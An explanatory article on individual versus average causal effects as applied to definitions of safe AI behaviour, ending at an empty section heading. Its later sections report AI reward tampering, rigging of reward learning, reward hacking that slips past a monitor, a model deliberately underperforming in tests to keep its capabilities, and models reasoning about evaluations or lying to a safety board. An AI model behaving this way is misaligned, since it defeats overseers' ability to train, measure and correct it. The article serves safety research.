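# Individual and average causal effects in definitions of safe AI behaviour

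## What is the difference between no effect on anyone and no effect on average?

In causal inference, an effect is the difference between what happens after an action and what would have happened without it. This difference can be defined for a single case or averaged over many cases. An action can change every case and still have an average effect of zero, because the increases and decreases cancel. Statisticians have argued over the distinction since the 1930s.

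The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because many proposed standards of safe or fair behaviour forbid one thing from affecting another. For example, a system must not influence its own reward signal or its users' opinions, and a person's race must not influence the system's decisions about them. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes how fairness researchers first based their standards only on the statistics of decisions, and later on whether a sensitive trait causes the decision. A ban on an effect is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the effect must be zero in each case or only on average.

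### Potential outcomes

A *unit* is the single case to which an effect happens. For now, let the unit be one user of a recommender system, software that picks posts for people to read. Each user i has two *potential outcomes*: Yᵢ(1), the opinion the user would hold with the recommender switched on, and Yᵢ(0), the opinion the same user would hold with it off. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, gives the standard definitions built on these. The *individual effect* is

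τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),

and the *average effect* is the mean of the τᵢ over all N users, which equals the mean of the Yᵢ(1) minus the mean of the Yᵢ(0). Outside a simulator, nobody ever observes both potential outcomes of one unit together, and for that reason data do not in general reveal individual effects.

The notation assumes, as Ding spells out, that there is one version of the treatment and that no unit's outcome depends on what other units received. The second part is doubtful on a platform where people argue with each other. A user may change her mind because her brother's feed changed, even if her own did not. We can allow for this by letting each outcome depend on the full list of who received what, but each person then has many more potential outcomes.

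The outcome that did not happen may not even have a definite value. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions*, doubt that there is a precise answer, even a probabilistic one, to the question of what a soldier would have earned outside the army. They propose predicting the mean outcome under each treatment separately and never pairing two outcomes of one person. This still allows an average criterion, which compares two means, but not an individual criterion, because without the pairing there is no individual effect to forbid. Anyone who wants to protect individual users from influence therefore has to accept that it is meaningful to talk about what a user would otherwise have thought.

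### Four users and four criteria

Suppose four users each have an opinion on some proposal, either 0 (against) or 1 (for). Without the recommender, their opinions would be (0, 0, 1, 1). With it, they are (1, 0, 0, 1). Half the users are in favour either way, so the average effect is zero. But the individual effects are (+1, 0, −1, 0), because the recommender changed the opinions of users 1 and 3.

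Four people's opinions, on a scale where 0 is neutral, might change from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (+1, −1, +1, −1). The mean is still 0, but everyone's opinion has changed and the group has split into two camps. A pollster would see the change in the spread of opinions, but not in the mean.

These cases separate four requirements that someone might have in mind when asking for "no effect":

1. No individual effect: Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) for every unit.
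2. Same distribution: the outcomes with the action form the same collection of values as the outcomes without it, no matter who holds which.
3. No average effect within any observed group, where a group consists of units that share some recorded trait which the action cannot alter, such as age.
4. No average effect overall.

An *individual criterion* requires "no individual effect", meaning that no unit is affected. An *average criterion* requires only that the mean effect be zero, over the whole population or within each group, so individual units can still be affected.

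If no unit changes, all the other requirements hold. If the distribution stays the same, so does its mean. If the average effect is zero in every group, it is zero overall, because the overall average effect is the average of the group effects, weighted by group size. Small examples show that the converse of each statement is false.

| Opinions without → with the recommender | Groups | No individual effect | Same distribution | No group average effect | No overall average effect |
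|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) → (1, 0, 0, 1) | users 1, 2; users 3, 4 | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) → (1, 0, 0, 1) | users 1, 3; users 2, 4 | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) → (+1, −1, +1, −1) | users 1, 2; users 3, 4 | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) → (+1, +1, −1, −1) | users 1, 2; users 3, 4 | fails | fails | fails | holds |

"Same distribution" and "no group average effect" do not imply each other. Suppose users 1 and 2 live in town and users 3 and 4 in the country. The swap raises the mean opinion by half a point in town and lowers it by half a point in the country, but leaves the distribution over all four users unchanged. The split into camps changes the distribution but leaves each group's mean at 0. Even together, the two requirements do not imply the individual criterion. If user 1 is grouped with user 3 instead, the swap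 satisfies both requirements, although two people still change sides.

The protection the group requirement gives depends on how fine the groups are. With everyone in one group, it only rules out an overall average effect, and with one unit per group, it becomes the individual criterion. A designer who has recorded only age and country gets something in between. When an outcome can take only two values, the mean determines the whole distribution. For yes-or-no opinions, "same distribution" and "no overall average effect" are therefore equivalent, which is why the split into camps needed a third value.

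The mean size of the individual effects, the mean of |τᵢ|, ignores their signs, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. It is ½ in the swap and 1 in the split. This mean is zero only if every individual effect is zero, although with infinitely many possible cases there can be exceptions whose total probability is zero. A rule requiring the mean size to be zero is therefore an individual criterion, even though it uses a mean.

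### The quarrel of 1935

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in a 1923 paper on crop trials, translated as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). Neyman imagined an urn for each crop variety, containing one ball for each plot of the field. Each ball was labelled with the yield that variety would give on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn removed the balls for the same plot from all the others.

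*Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1996) recounts a 1935 dispute between Neyman and Ronald Fisher. In March of that year, Neyman read a paper to a section of the Royal Statistical Society, arguing that the usual test for the Latin square, a popular field layout, might show differences between treatments where on average there were none. Fisher, who had developed the methods Neyman was criticising, opened the discussion with heavy sarcasm. The two men had different hypotheses in mind. Fisher's was that the treatments make no difference to the yield of any plot, and Neyman's was that the differences average to zero over the field.

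Neyman had a practical reason for asking about the average effect. In the record reprinted in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014), he calls it immaterial for agriculture if two varieties react a little differently to local soil. He wanted to know whether "on a larger field they are able to give equal or different yields". Fisher declined to argue about which question was more important and complained that Neyman had misunderstood the purpose of the test. Sabbaghi and Rubin also found that Neyman's algebra left out terms for the way treatments interact with soil, so his conclusions about the layouts do not hold in general. The distinction between the two questions does not depend on the faulty algebra. *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (2016) uses the now common names "sharp null" for no effect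 on any unit and "weak null" for no effect on average.

Sabbaghi and Rubin use a field of four plots to show how much the hypotheses can differ. Under one treatment the plots would yield 10, 10, 20 and 30; under the other, 15, 2, 3 and 50. The mean yield is 17.5 under both, so Neyman's hypothesis, the weakest of the four requirements, is true. The other three fail because the yield of every plot changes, by +5, −8, −17 and +20, and the mean size of the change is 12.5. The field consists of two blocks of two plots, and the mean yields of the blocks also change, by −1.5 and +1.5.

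The sharp null is named after Fisher partly by convention. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, objects that Fisher never wrote down potential outcomes and usually assumed that a treatment adds the same amount to every unit. Under that assumption, no effect on any unit and no effect on average are equivalent, because a constant effect with a mean of zero is zero for every unit. The two hypotheses differ only when effects vary between units.

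Later statisticians disagreed about which hypothesis deserves attention. Oscar Kempthorne, quoted by Sabbaghi and Rubin, thought Fisher's was better for basic research, where researchers should want to discover that treatments act differently on different plots and explain why. He accepted Neyman's for technological questions about one particular batch of material. *In which I side with Neyman over Fisher* (Gelman, 2013) reports a harsher complaint from Stephen Senn, who finds Neyman's hypothesis an odd one to test because many nonzero effects would hardly ever cancel exactly. Gelman still prefers Neyman's approach because he wants to estimate an average effect and has little interest in testing whether it is zero.

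Senn's complaint is much weaker when a zero average is a design goal. Exact cancelling would be a strange coincidence in a wheat field, but an engineer can impose a zero average on an AI system as a constraint, and training can then find behaviour whose effects on different people cancel. In the discussion under Gelman's post, Senn adds that if effects cancel within each of two groups of patients, they will almost surely not cancel in a new group drawn at random from both. This applies to AI systems too, since a system that has no average effect on today's users may well have one on next year's. If it affects none of these users, it also has no average effect on any sample of them.

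Whether an average effect is zero also depends on the measuring scale. If two users at 2 move to 1 and 3, their mean stays at 2, but the mean of the squares rises from 4 to 5. Effects that are equal on one scale can also be unequal on another. Kempthorne imagined a treatment that adds exactly 5 to the square root of every unit's outcome, so a unit at 25 gains 75 and a unit at 100 gains 125. By contrast, a user whose opinion is the same with and without the recommender is unaffected on any scale.

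### Models that replay a single case

A list of potential outcomes records what would happen to each unit. A *structural causal model* adds the mechanism that produces the list. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such models, which go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. All randomness comes from background factors, which have a probability distribution. Every other variable is a fixed function of its causes and its own background factor, so nothing random remains once we fix one setting, e, of all the background factors. To replay the case under another action, we keep e the same, replace the action, and recompute everything downstream.

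The swap fits into such a model. Let e be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probability ¼ each, let d be 1 if the system shows political posts and 0 if it shows apolitical ones, and let the opinion O(d, e) follow the four users above:

| Setting e | O(0, e) | O(1, e) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average effect is the expected value of the last column, which is 0. A coarser model, containing only the probability of each opinion given each kind of post, would have ½ for every entry and would be identical for a recommender that affects nobody. Carey makes the same point with two models of a lawn and a sprinkler, built to match in how often the grass is healthy with the sprinkler on and how often with it off. In one model, a minority of lawns thrive only without water, while in the other, watering never hurts a lawn.

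Everitt and colleagues represent an agent using a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent tries to make large) and the rest are ordinary variables. Their running example has three nodes. The decision D is which posts to show, O is the user's opinion, and the utility U is the number of clicks. Arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. Once the agent has a policy and the other nodes have their functions and background factors, the result is an ordinary structural causal model.

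Suppose that a user with opinion 1 clicks twice and a user with opinion 0 clicks once, whatever the post. Expected clicks are then 1.5 for either kind of post, so the agent is indifferent, even though political posts get one more click in setting 1 and one fewer in setting 3. Because expected utility is an average over e, a standard that refers only to the agent's expected utility does not reflect changes that cancel out, unless it also includes a condition on individual settings.

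### What counts as a unit

So far, the units have been users, plots and settings of e. In definitions of AI behaviour, "unit" can mean three things, and the moral weight of the same formula depends on which one is meant.

A unit can be a person. The average is then taken over people who all exist, and each of them experiences their own effect.

When an agent does not know which of several possible environments it is acting in, the average can run over those environments, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the agent gives probability ½ to each of two environments, and its action would raise some quantity by 1 in one and lower it by 1 in the other. The average effect is zero only because the agent is uncertain which environment is real. In either environment, the action changes the quantity by 1.

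A unit can also be a random draw of all the background factors, called a setting e. This is the widest meaning, since e can include who the user is, what the environment is like and how every random event turns out. A single setting may therefore contain many people. If the protected variable is the share of users in favour of the proposal, the swap leaves that share unchanged in every setting, even though two users change sides. The swap then passes an individual criterion whose units are settings. A definition therefore has to name both its unit and the variable it protects.

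Two recommenders can both have an effect of zero, averaged over users and coin tosses, and still differ morally. Suppose each starts with four neutral users. The first always pushes users 1 and 3 to +1 and users 2 and 4 to −1. The second tosses a fair coin for each user to decide whether to push them to +1 or −1, so the expected effect is zero for each person separately. If a push downwards is a loss, user 1's gain under the first recommender does nothing for user 2. Moral philosophers use the term "separateness of persons" for the idea that one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss. Under the second recommender, the same person stands to gain and to lose, and she might reasonably accept the gamble.

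A defender of averaging over people can point out that both systems give the same even odds to someone who does not yet know which of the four users she will be. But this defence depends on her not knowing, and anyone who knows the sorter's rule knows where user 2 will end up. The system's own ignorance cannot replace hers, because its probabilities may be wrong and she never agreed to take a risk based on them.

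Using the coins is also objectionable, because it leaves four people with opinions they would not otherwise have held. Money lost on one toss can be won back on the next, but pushing an opinion to −1 is not made right by the fact that it could have moved to +1. Averaging over uncertainty is easiest to defend when the person affected would take the gamble. It is a poor answer to someone who objects to any interference, in either direction.

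## Can an agent tamper with its reward while leaving it unchanged on average?

An agent can change its reward in every possible case, and benefit from doing so, without changing the reward's average over those cases. This problem arises in *reinforcement learning*, a way of training in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a number called the reward. Designers can rarely write a formula for this number that covers everything they care about, so many systems learn the formula, or *reward function*, from human feedback. If an agent pursues reward while it is still learning the reward function, its actions can influence the feedback and therefore what counts as success.

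*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would limit reward tampering, an average criterion called *unriggable* and an individual criterion called *uninfluenceable*. The units here are the environments the agent might be in, so the average is taken over the agent's own uncertainty about which one it is in.

### What the two definitions require

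The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. A complete *history*, h, lists all of them. An *environment*, μ, gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the agent's next action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and starts with a *prior*, ξ, which gives each environment a probability. A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history. A reward-learning process, ρ, is a rule that gives each reward function a probability once the history is complete:

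P(R | h, ρ).

To state the average criterion, take the reward functions that are still possible after h and average them, weighted by these probabilities:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R.

The result is a reward function. The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) is the same whichever policy the agent follows. This must hold from the start and from every partly completed history.

The individual criterion needs a rule, η, that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone. The process is uninfluenceable if some such rule satisfies, for every history,

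P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

On the right-hand side, the history changes only the probability of each environment. The environment already determines the target reward, and the agent learns what it is, just as a blood test reveals a blood group without altering it.

The individual criterion therefore protects the target reward but lets the agent's estimate of it change. An agent that asks a question may become certain of its reward function when, in the same environment, it would have stayed undecided without asking. Asking has an individual effect on the estimate, as all learning does, so a rule against such effects would forbid learning.

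Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever an agent plans to observe, the probability it expects to assign to an environment afterwards equals the probability it assigns now. So if the target reward depends only on the environment, the expected reward function cannot depend on the policy. But some unriggable processes are influenceable, as an example about a family shows.

### Banker or doctor

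A child who cannot decide between banking and medicine asks one parent. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function, which is R_B after "banker" and R_D after "doctor". Reward is easier to earn in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 under R_B and 1 under R_D. An environment is a pair of answers, the mother's and the father's, that each would give if asked. Armstrong and colleagues consider three priors over these pairs.

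| Environment (mother's answer, father's answer) | Reward if the child asks the mother | Reward if the child asks the father | Prior 1: parents agree | Prior 2: all pairs equally likely | Prior 3: known disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | R_B | R_B | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| BD | R_B | R_D | 0 | ¼ | 1 |
| DB | R_D | R_B | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| DD | R_D | R_D | ½ | ¼ | 0 |

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The rule η gives R_B in environment BB and R_D in DD, and the child learns which environment it is in by asking either parent.

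If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child learns nothing from the answer and picks a career by picking which parent to ask. Since R_B gives a higher reward, a child who maximises reward asks the mother.

When all four pairs are equally likely, each parent says "banker" with probability ½, so the expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks, and the process is unriggable. Yet in environments BD and DB, the choice of parent decides the career. If we code banker as 1 and doctor as 0, asking the father instead of the mother has effects of 0, −1, +1 and 0 in the four environments, the same pattern as for the four users of the recommender.

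A proof by contradiction confirms that this process is not uninfluenceable. Suppose a suitable rule η existed. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", environments BB and BD remain possible, with equal probability, and the reward function is certainly R_B. The probabilities that η assigns to R_B in those two environments must therefore average 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, η must assign R_B probability 1 in BD. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", BD and DD remain possible and the reward function is certainly R_D. By the same reasoning, η must assign R_D probability 1 in BD, which contradicts the first result.

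In this example, asking the mother instead of the father raises the probability of R_B by P(BD) − P(DB). This difference is the average effect, and the process is unriggable when it is zero. The process is uninfluenceable only when P(BD) + P(DB), the mean size of the individual effects, is zero, because the contradiction arises again if there is any chance that the parents disagree.

### How the agent gains

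A chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows that this kind of influence can be harmful, even though the child, with four equally likely pairs, has no reason to prefer one parent to the other. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black. Normally its reward function matches its side. R_white is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise, and R_black is 1 − R_white. But before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions without swapping the sides. After a swap, an agent playing white is rewarded when black wins.

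The coin is fair, so R_white has probability ½ with or without the swap. The expected reward function is also the same, ½R_white + ½(1 − R_white), which equals ½ for every game. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Suppose, ignoring draws, that the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and loses all of them when it tries to lose. Its expected reward is then ½ without the swap and 1 with it.

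| | White, R_white | White, R_black | Black, R_white | Black, R_black | Probability of R_white | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Swap | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| A second coin picks the reward | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ¾ |

The gain comes entirely from the correlation between the reward function and the side the agent plays. Without the swap the two always match, and after it they never do. The row with a second coin, added here for comparison, has no correlation and falls halfway between. The formula for the value of a policy π explains why this matters:

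V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

Both the probability of each reward function and the score it gives depend on the history. The agent can therefore gain by pairing each reward function with histories in which it is easy to satisfy. Unriggability doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the average reward function to stay constant. If we treat each outcome of the coin toss as a unit, the swap reverses the reward in every unit.

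A milder example is a household robot whose owner will decide in an hour whether it should tidy or cook, with both equally likely. If the robot instead tosses a coin and starts immediately, it saves an hour and each task still has probability ½, but the owner no longer makes the decision.

### A balance that new information upsets

According to the essay *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, an unriggable process can also easily become riggable when the agent learns something new. Suppose all four pairs of answers are equally likely, but the child finds the mother's diary before asking anyone. If the diary shows that she favours banking, only BB and BD remain possible. Asking the mother now leads to R_B for certain, while asking the father leads to it with probability ½, so the process is riggable. A child who prefers banking can plan to read the diary first, then ask the mother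 when it favours banking and the father when it does not. This plan raises the probability of R_B from ½ to ¾.

A process that includes the diary is not unriggable, because the definition requires the balance to hold from every partial history onwards. This makes the condition very demanding, since a designer has to foresee every source of information the agent might come across and ensure that none upsets the balance. If the parents always agree, the diary does no harm, because it changes the child's expectations about both answers equally.

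New abilities can do as much damage as new information. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for letting users into the private part of a forum if they know the password. At first the bot only checks what each user types. If it then gains the ability to ask users for the password, the process is still uninfluenceable, because what users know does not depend on the bot. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that a bot that can talk to users can also tell them the password while nominally asking for it. More users then enter it correctly, and the bot earns more reward.

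### When the two criteria are equivalent

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same probabilities of observations and the same expected reward function after every history. A policy's value depends only on these two things, so the same behaviour is optimal for both processes.

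For the child with four equally likely pairs, the environments can stay as they are if the target rewards change:

- in BB, the target is (3/2)R_B − ½R_D;
- in BD and DB, it is ½R_B + ½R_D;
- in DD, it is (3/2)R_D − ½R_B.

Each target depends only on the environment, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and the expected reward function is

½[(3/2)R_B − ½R_D] + ½[½R_B + ½R_D] = R_B.

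That is what the child had before. If the father says "doctor", BD and DD remain possible and the same calculation gives R_D. The other two histories work the same way. The targets give a reward of 14.5 in BB, 5.5 in the mixed environments and −3.5 in DD. The average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10, and the average of −3.5 and 5.5 is 1.

The equivalence offers some reassurance, because an agent with an unriggable process behaves like a consistent learner, one that seeks information about a fixed target. But nobody chose that target. If both parents say "banker", the target subtracts half of whatever the child would earn as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. If they disagree, the target is an even mixture of the two careers, although the actual child pursues only one, depending on which parent it asked.

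*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive construction that leaves R_B and R_D unchanged. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, every question and answer has the same probability as before. But with the ghost, the other parent would have given the same answer if asked. You can't tell the ghost from two independent parents from a record of questions and answers alone. This is an example of the wider problem that different models can fit the same data.

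In the chess example, the larger set of environments must include some where the coin would land heads if the agent left the rewards alone and tails if it swapped them. If the toss would really have come out the same either way, these environments are a mathematical convenience and don't reassure an engineer who cares about what the swap did to the reward on this toss.

### Sacrificing reward with certainty

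A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every reward function it might adopt. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking her leads to R_B and a score of 10 − 1 = 9, and asking the father leads to R_D and a score of 1, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother. But asking the father would have scored 10 rather than 9 under R_B, and 1 rather than 0 under R_D.

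Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. An agent does this when every possible outcome of its chosen policy scores lower than every possible outcome of some alternative, on all the reward functions the process might produce. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward never does this if its process is unriggable. For each reward function, there is a threshold that all outcomes of the better policy score above and all outcomes of the worse one score below. If the choice of policy cannot change the average reward function, the expected threshold is the same for both policies, so the better policy has the higher expected reward.

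They also prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. The relabelling must preserve weighted averages but is otherwise unrestricted. A riggable process may therefore seem to work well because of the particular rewards attached to it. The chess agent, whose process is unriggable, never sacrifices reward in this sense, so looking for such sacrifices would not reveal its swap.

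### The gridworld experiments

The same researchers built the family example as a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Taking the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, taking the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. Until the agent has asked a parent, the learning process assigns R_B and R_D equal probability, even when the agent could predict the answer.

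The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward follows each action in each situation. A "standard" agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. A "counterfactual" agent's target was fixed as what it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. In the table, the nominal value is an agent's score under the reward function it ended up with, and the true value is its score under the mother's answer, which the researchers treated as correct.

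| Parents' answers | Agent | Learned behaviour | Nominal value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (riggable) | standard | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | counterfactual | goes straight to the money | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (riggable) | standard | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| | counterfactual | goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 | 0.9 |
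| All four pairs equally likely (unriggable) | standard | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| | counterfactual | asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely (uninfluenceable) | both | ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent could predict the mother's answer, but the process counted the answer only once she had given it. The agent therefore spent four extra turns on a pointless question, which was certain to lose it reward. When both parents would say "doctor", asking would have replaced an even mixture of the two rewards with R_D, which offered little. The standard agent avoided the question and took the money, for a nominal reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct standard, it achieved nothing and wasted a turn.

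When all four pairs were equally likely, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. The round trip took three turns, so the agent scored 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. But the father disagreed with the mother in half the environments, and there the agent fetched the wrong object and its true score was −0.3. Its true average was therefore (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent took five turns and averaged 5.0, so the standard agent saved two turns but lost more than half the true value.

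The figure of 2.45 assumes that the mother is the authority. If the father were the authority instead, the standard agent's true value would be 5.2. In either case, the reward depends on the choice of parent in half the environments. All these values can be worked out by hand, so the experiments mainly show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad policies without special prompting.

### The counterfactual repair and its costs

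The counterfactual agent is an example of a general repair, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what the note says, but an agent told to maximise the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. The repair is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write a note, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

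Formally, the designer picks a default policy, π₀, and defines the target in each environment by imagining that the agent follows it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's actual policy does not appear, so the target is uninfluenceable whatever the original process was like.

Designers can also correct only the average reward, by adding a term to the reward functions after each action. This makes the process unriggable but can produce strange rewards. Suppose one action always leads to reward R, and another leads to R or R′ with equal probability. If the first action is the default, the correction changes the second action's possible rewards from R and R′ to (3/2)R − ½R′ and ½R + ½R′. These average to R, but an agent that receives (3/2)R − ½R′ gains by doing badly on R′.

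The counterfactual repair has drawbacks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that it can take a lot of computation. The agent also has to predict what people would have said in a world that never happened, which is possible only if feedback works the same way there as in the actual world. Anyone who doubts that such questions have definite answers will also doubt that the agent's target is well defined. The agent may also ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. For example, if the default is to stay switched off, users who notice a flaw in their instructions only because they see the agent at work would not have corrected it under the default.

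An uninfluenceable target also doesn't restrict how the agent learns about it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The agent leaves the user's preferences unchanged and meets the criterion, but it does something nobody wants. A definition that protects the reward therefore has to be combined with others that protect the people who supply it.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Settling so much in advance conflicts with another safeguard, the freedom to change one's mind about a system's goals.

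### Tampering as a forbidden act

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering by how the agent influences its reward. A designer assumes that certain conditions will hold, for example that the agent will not edit the program that computes its reward or dodge the user's corrections. The agent tampers with its reward function if it influences it by violating one of these conditions. Their model represents these conditions as a set of permitted combinations of situation and action.

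Under this definition, a single forbidden act is tampering even if its effects cancel out on average. The definition is still more permissive than a ban on all individual effects, because the agent may change its reward function in ways the designer intended. In one of their gridworlds, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, which is an individual effect on the reward function that the designer intended. The agent can also step on two squares that reverse the sign of the reward for rocks and for diamonds. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives tampers by using these squares to make both rewards positive, then collects everything.

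They define a second kind, *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function), in which the agent leaves the reward function alone and corrupts its inputs. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. The designer specifies how much the relation between the facts and the readings may vary, and the agent tampers if it pushes the relation outside that range. A car that made its GPS overstate its progress on half its trips and understate it on the rest could have an average error of zero and still be tampering on every trip.

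At one point they blur the distinction by describing an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is Armstrong's condition for an unriggable process. By that definition, the chess agent's process would count as uninfluenceable. The two designs they recommend as uninfluenceable do meet the stronger condition, because the agent can't control the target in either. One infers a fixed intended reward from the user's behaviour, and the other is the counterfactual repair.

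### Evidence from language models

Language models help produce the data that determine their rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training then steers the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) investigated whether a model's answers could distort this process.

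Researchers deliberately trained a small model to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you", so that good answers mentioned "AI" and poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI"; in 0.12%, only the rejected answer did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings gave the one with "AI" the higher score 76.9% of the time. After further training, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19.4% to 100%.

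This is rigging in Armstrong's sense, because the expected reward function depended on the policy that wrote the answers. As in the chess game, the effect relied on a correlation, here between the quality of an answer and an irrelevant word. When the researchers removed the correlation, the bias stopped growing. The rise to 100% exaggerates the influence on the reward. The better answers contained the word, so the share also rose when outside reward models that were not biased towards it picked the best of several answers. The reward model's preference between similar answers is more direct evidence of influence on the reward. All these figures are averages over prompts or pairs. Because the researchers built the pattern in, the figures do not show that a language model would develop it unaided.

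Evidence of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high reward through behaviour its developers did not intend, is more common. According to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), developers have reported it in recent leading models. In that paper's experiments, penalties from an automatic monitor prevented the hacks the monitor detected, but the model still learned the ones it missed. Reports of reward hacking are not necessarily reports of tampering, because Everitt and colleagues do not count exploiting a badly written reward function as tampering if the agent leaves the function and its inputs alone.

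Some models also reason about how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes tests of one such language model at the safety organisation Apollo Research. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. It did this without being prompted, in test scenarios that did not mention training. It seemed to be protecting goals that it apparently believed its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them.

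Højmark and Newman present single episodes from transcripts and say that the reasoning happens "occasionally". Such an episode shows that the model can reason about its training, but not that the episode affected the outcome of training, either in that case or on average. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train copies of the model with and without the episode and compare the results. An earlier report, Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, says that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests to avoid having capabilities removed, which is closer to an attempt to influence training.

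OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) measured a broader habit, namely how often models reason about grading, reward or monitoring that lies outside the task as described to them. During a stretch of the o3 model's training that included no alignment training, the share of alignment tests in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The broader habit was rare in everyday use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

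These averages hide large differences between situations. Between a late stage of that training and release, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test about falsifying logs, but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test of deliberate underperformance. In a third test, where the model could lie to a safety board, the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated during training without a significant net change, while reasoning about oversight became more common. The lack of a significant net change could mean that training altered no decisions, or that it made the model honest on some runs and dishonest on as many others.

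## Which definitions of an agent's incentives concern single cases, and which concern expectations?

An agent may have reason to influence many things besides its reward, such as a user's opinions or the button that switches it off. Researchers call such reasons *incentives* and have defined several kinds. All the definitions involve an expectation, because an optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility. Some concern what an optimal policy does in a single case, while others compare two further averages. In this section, a single case, or unit, is a setting e of all the background factors.

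### Response incentives

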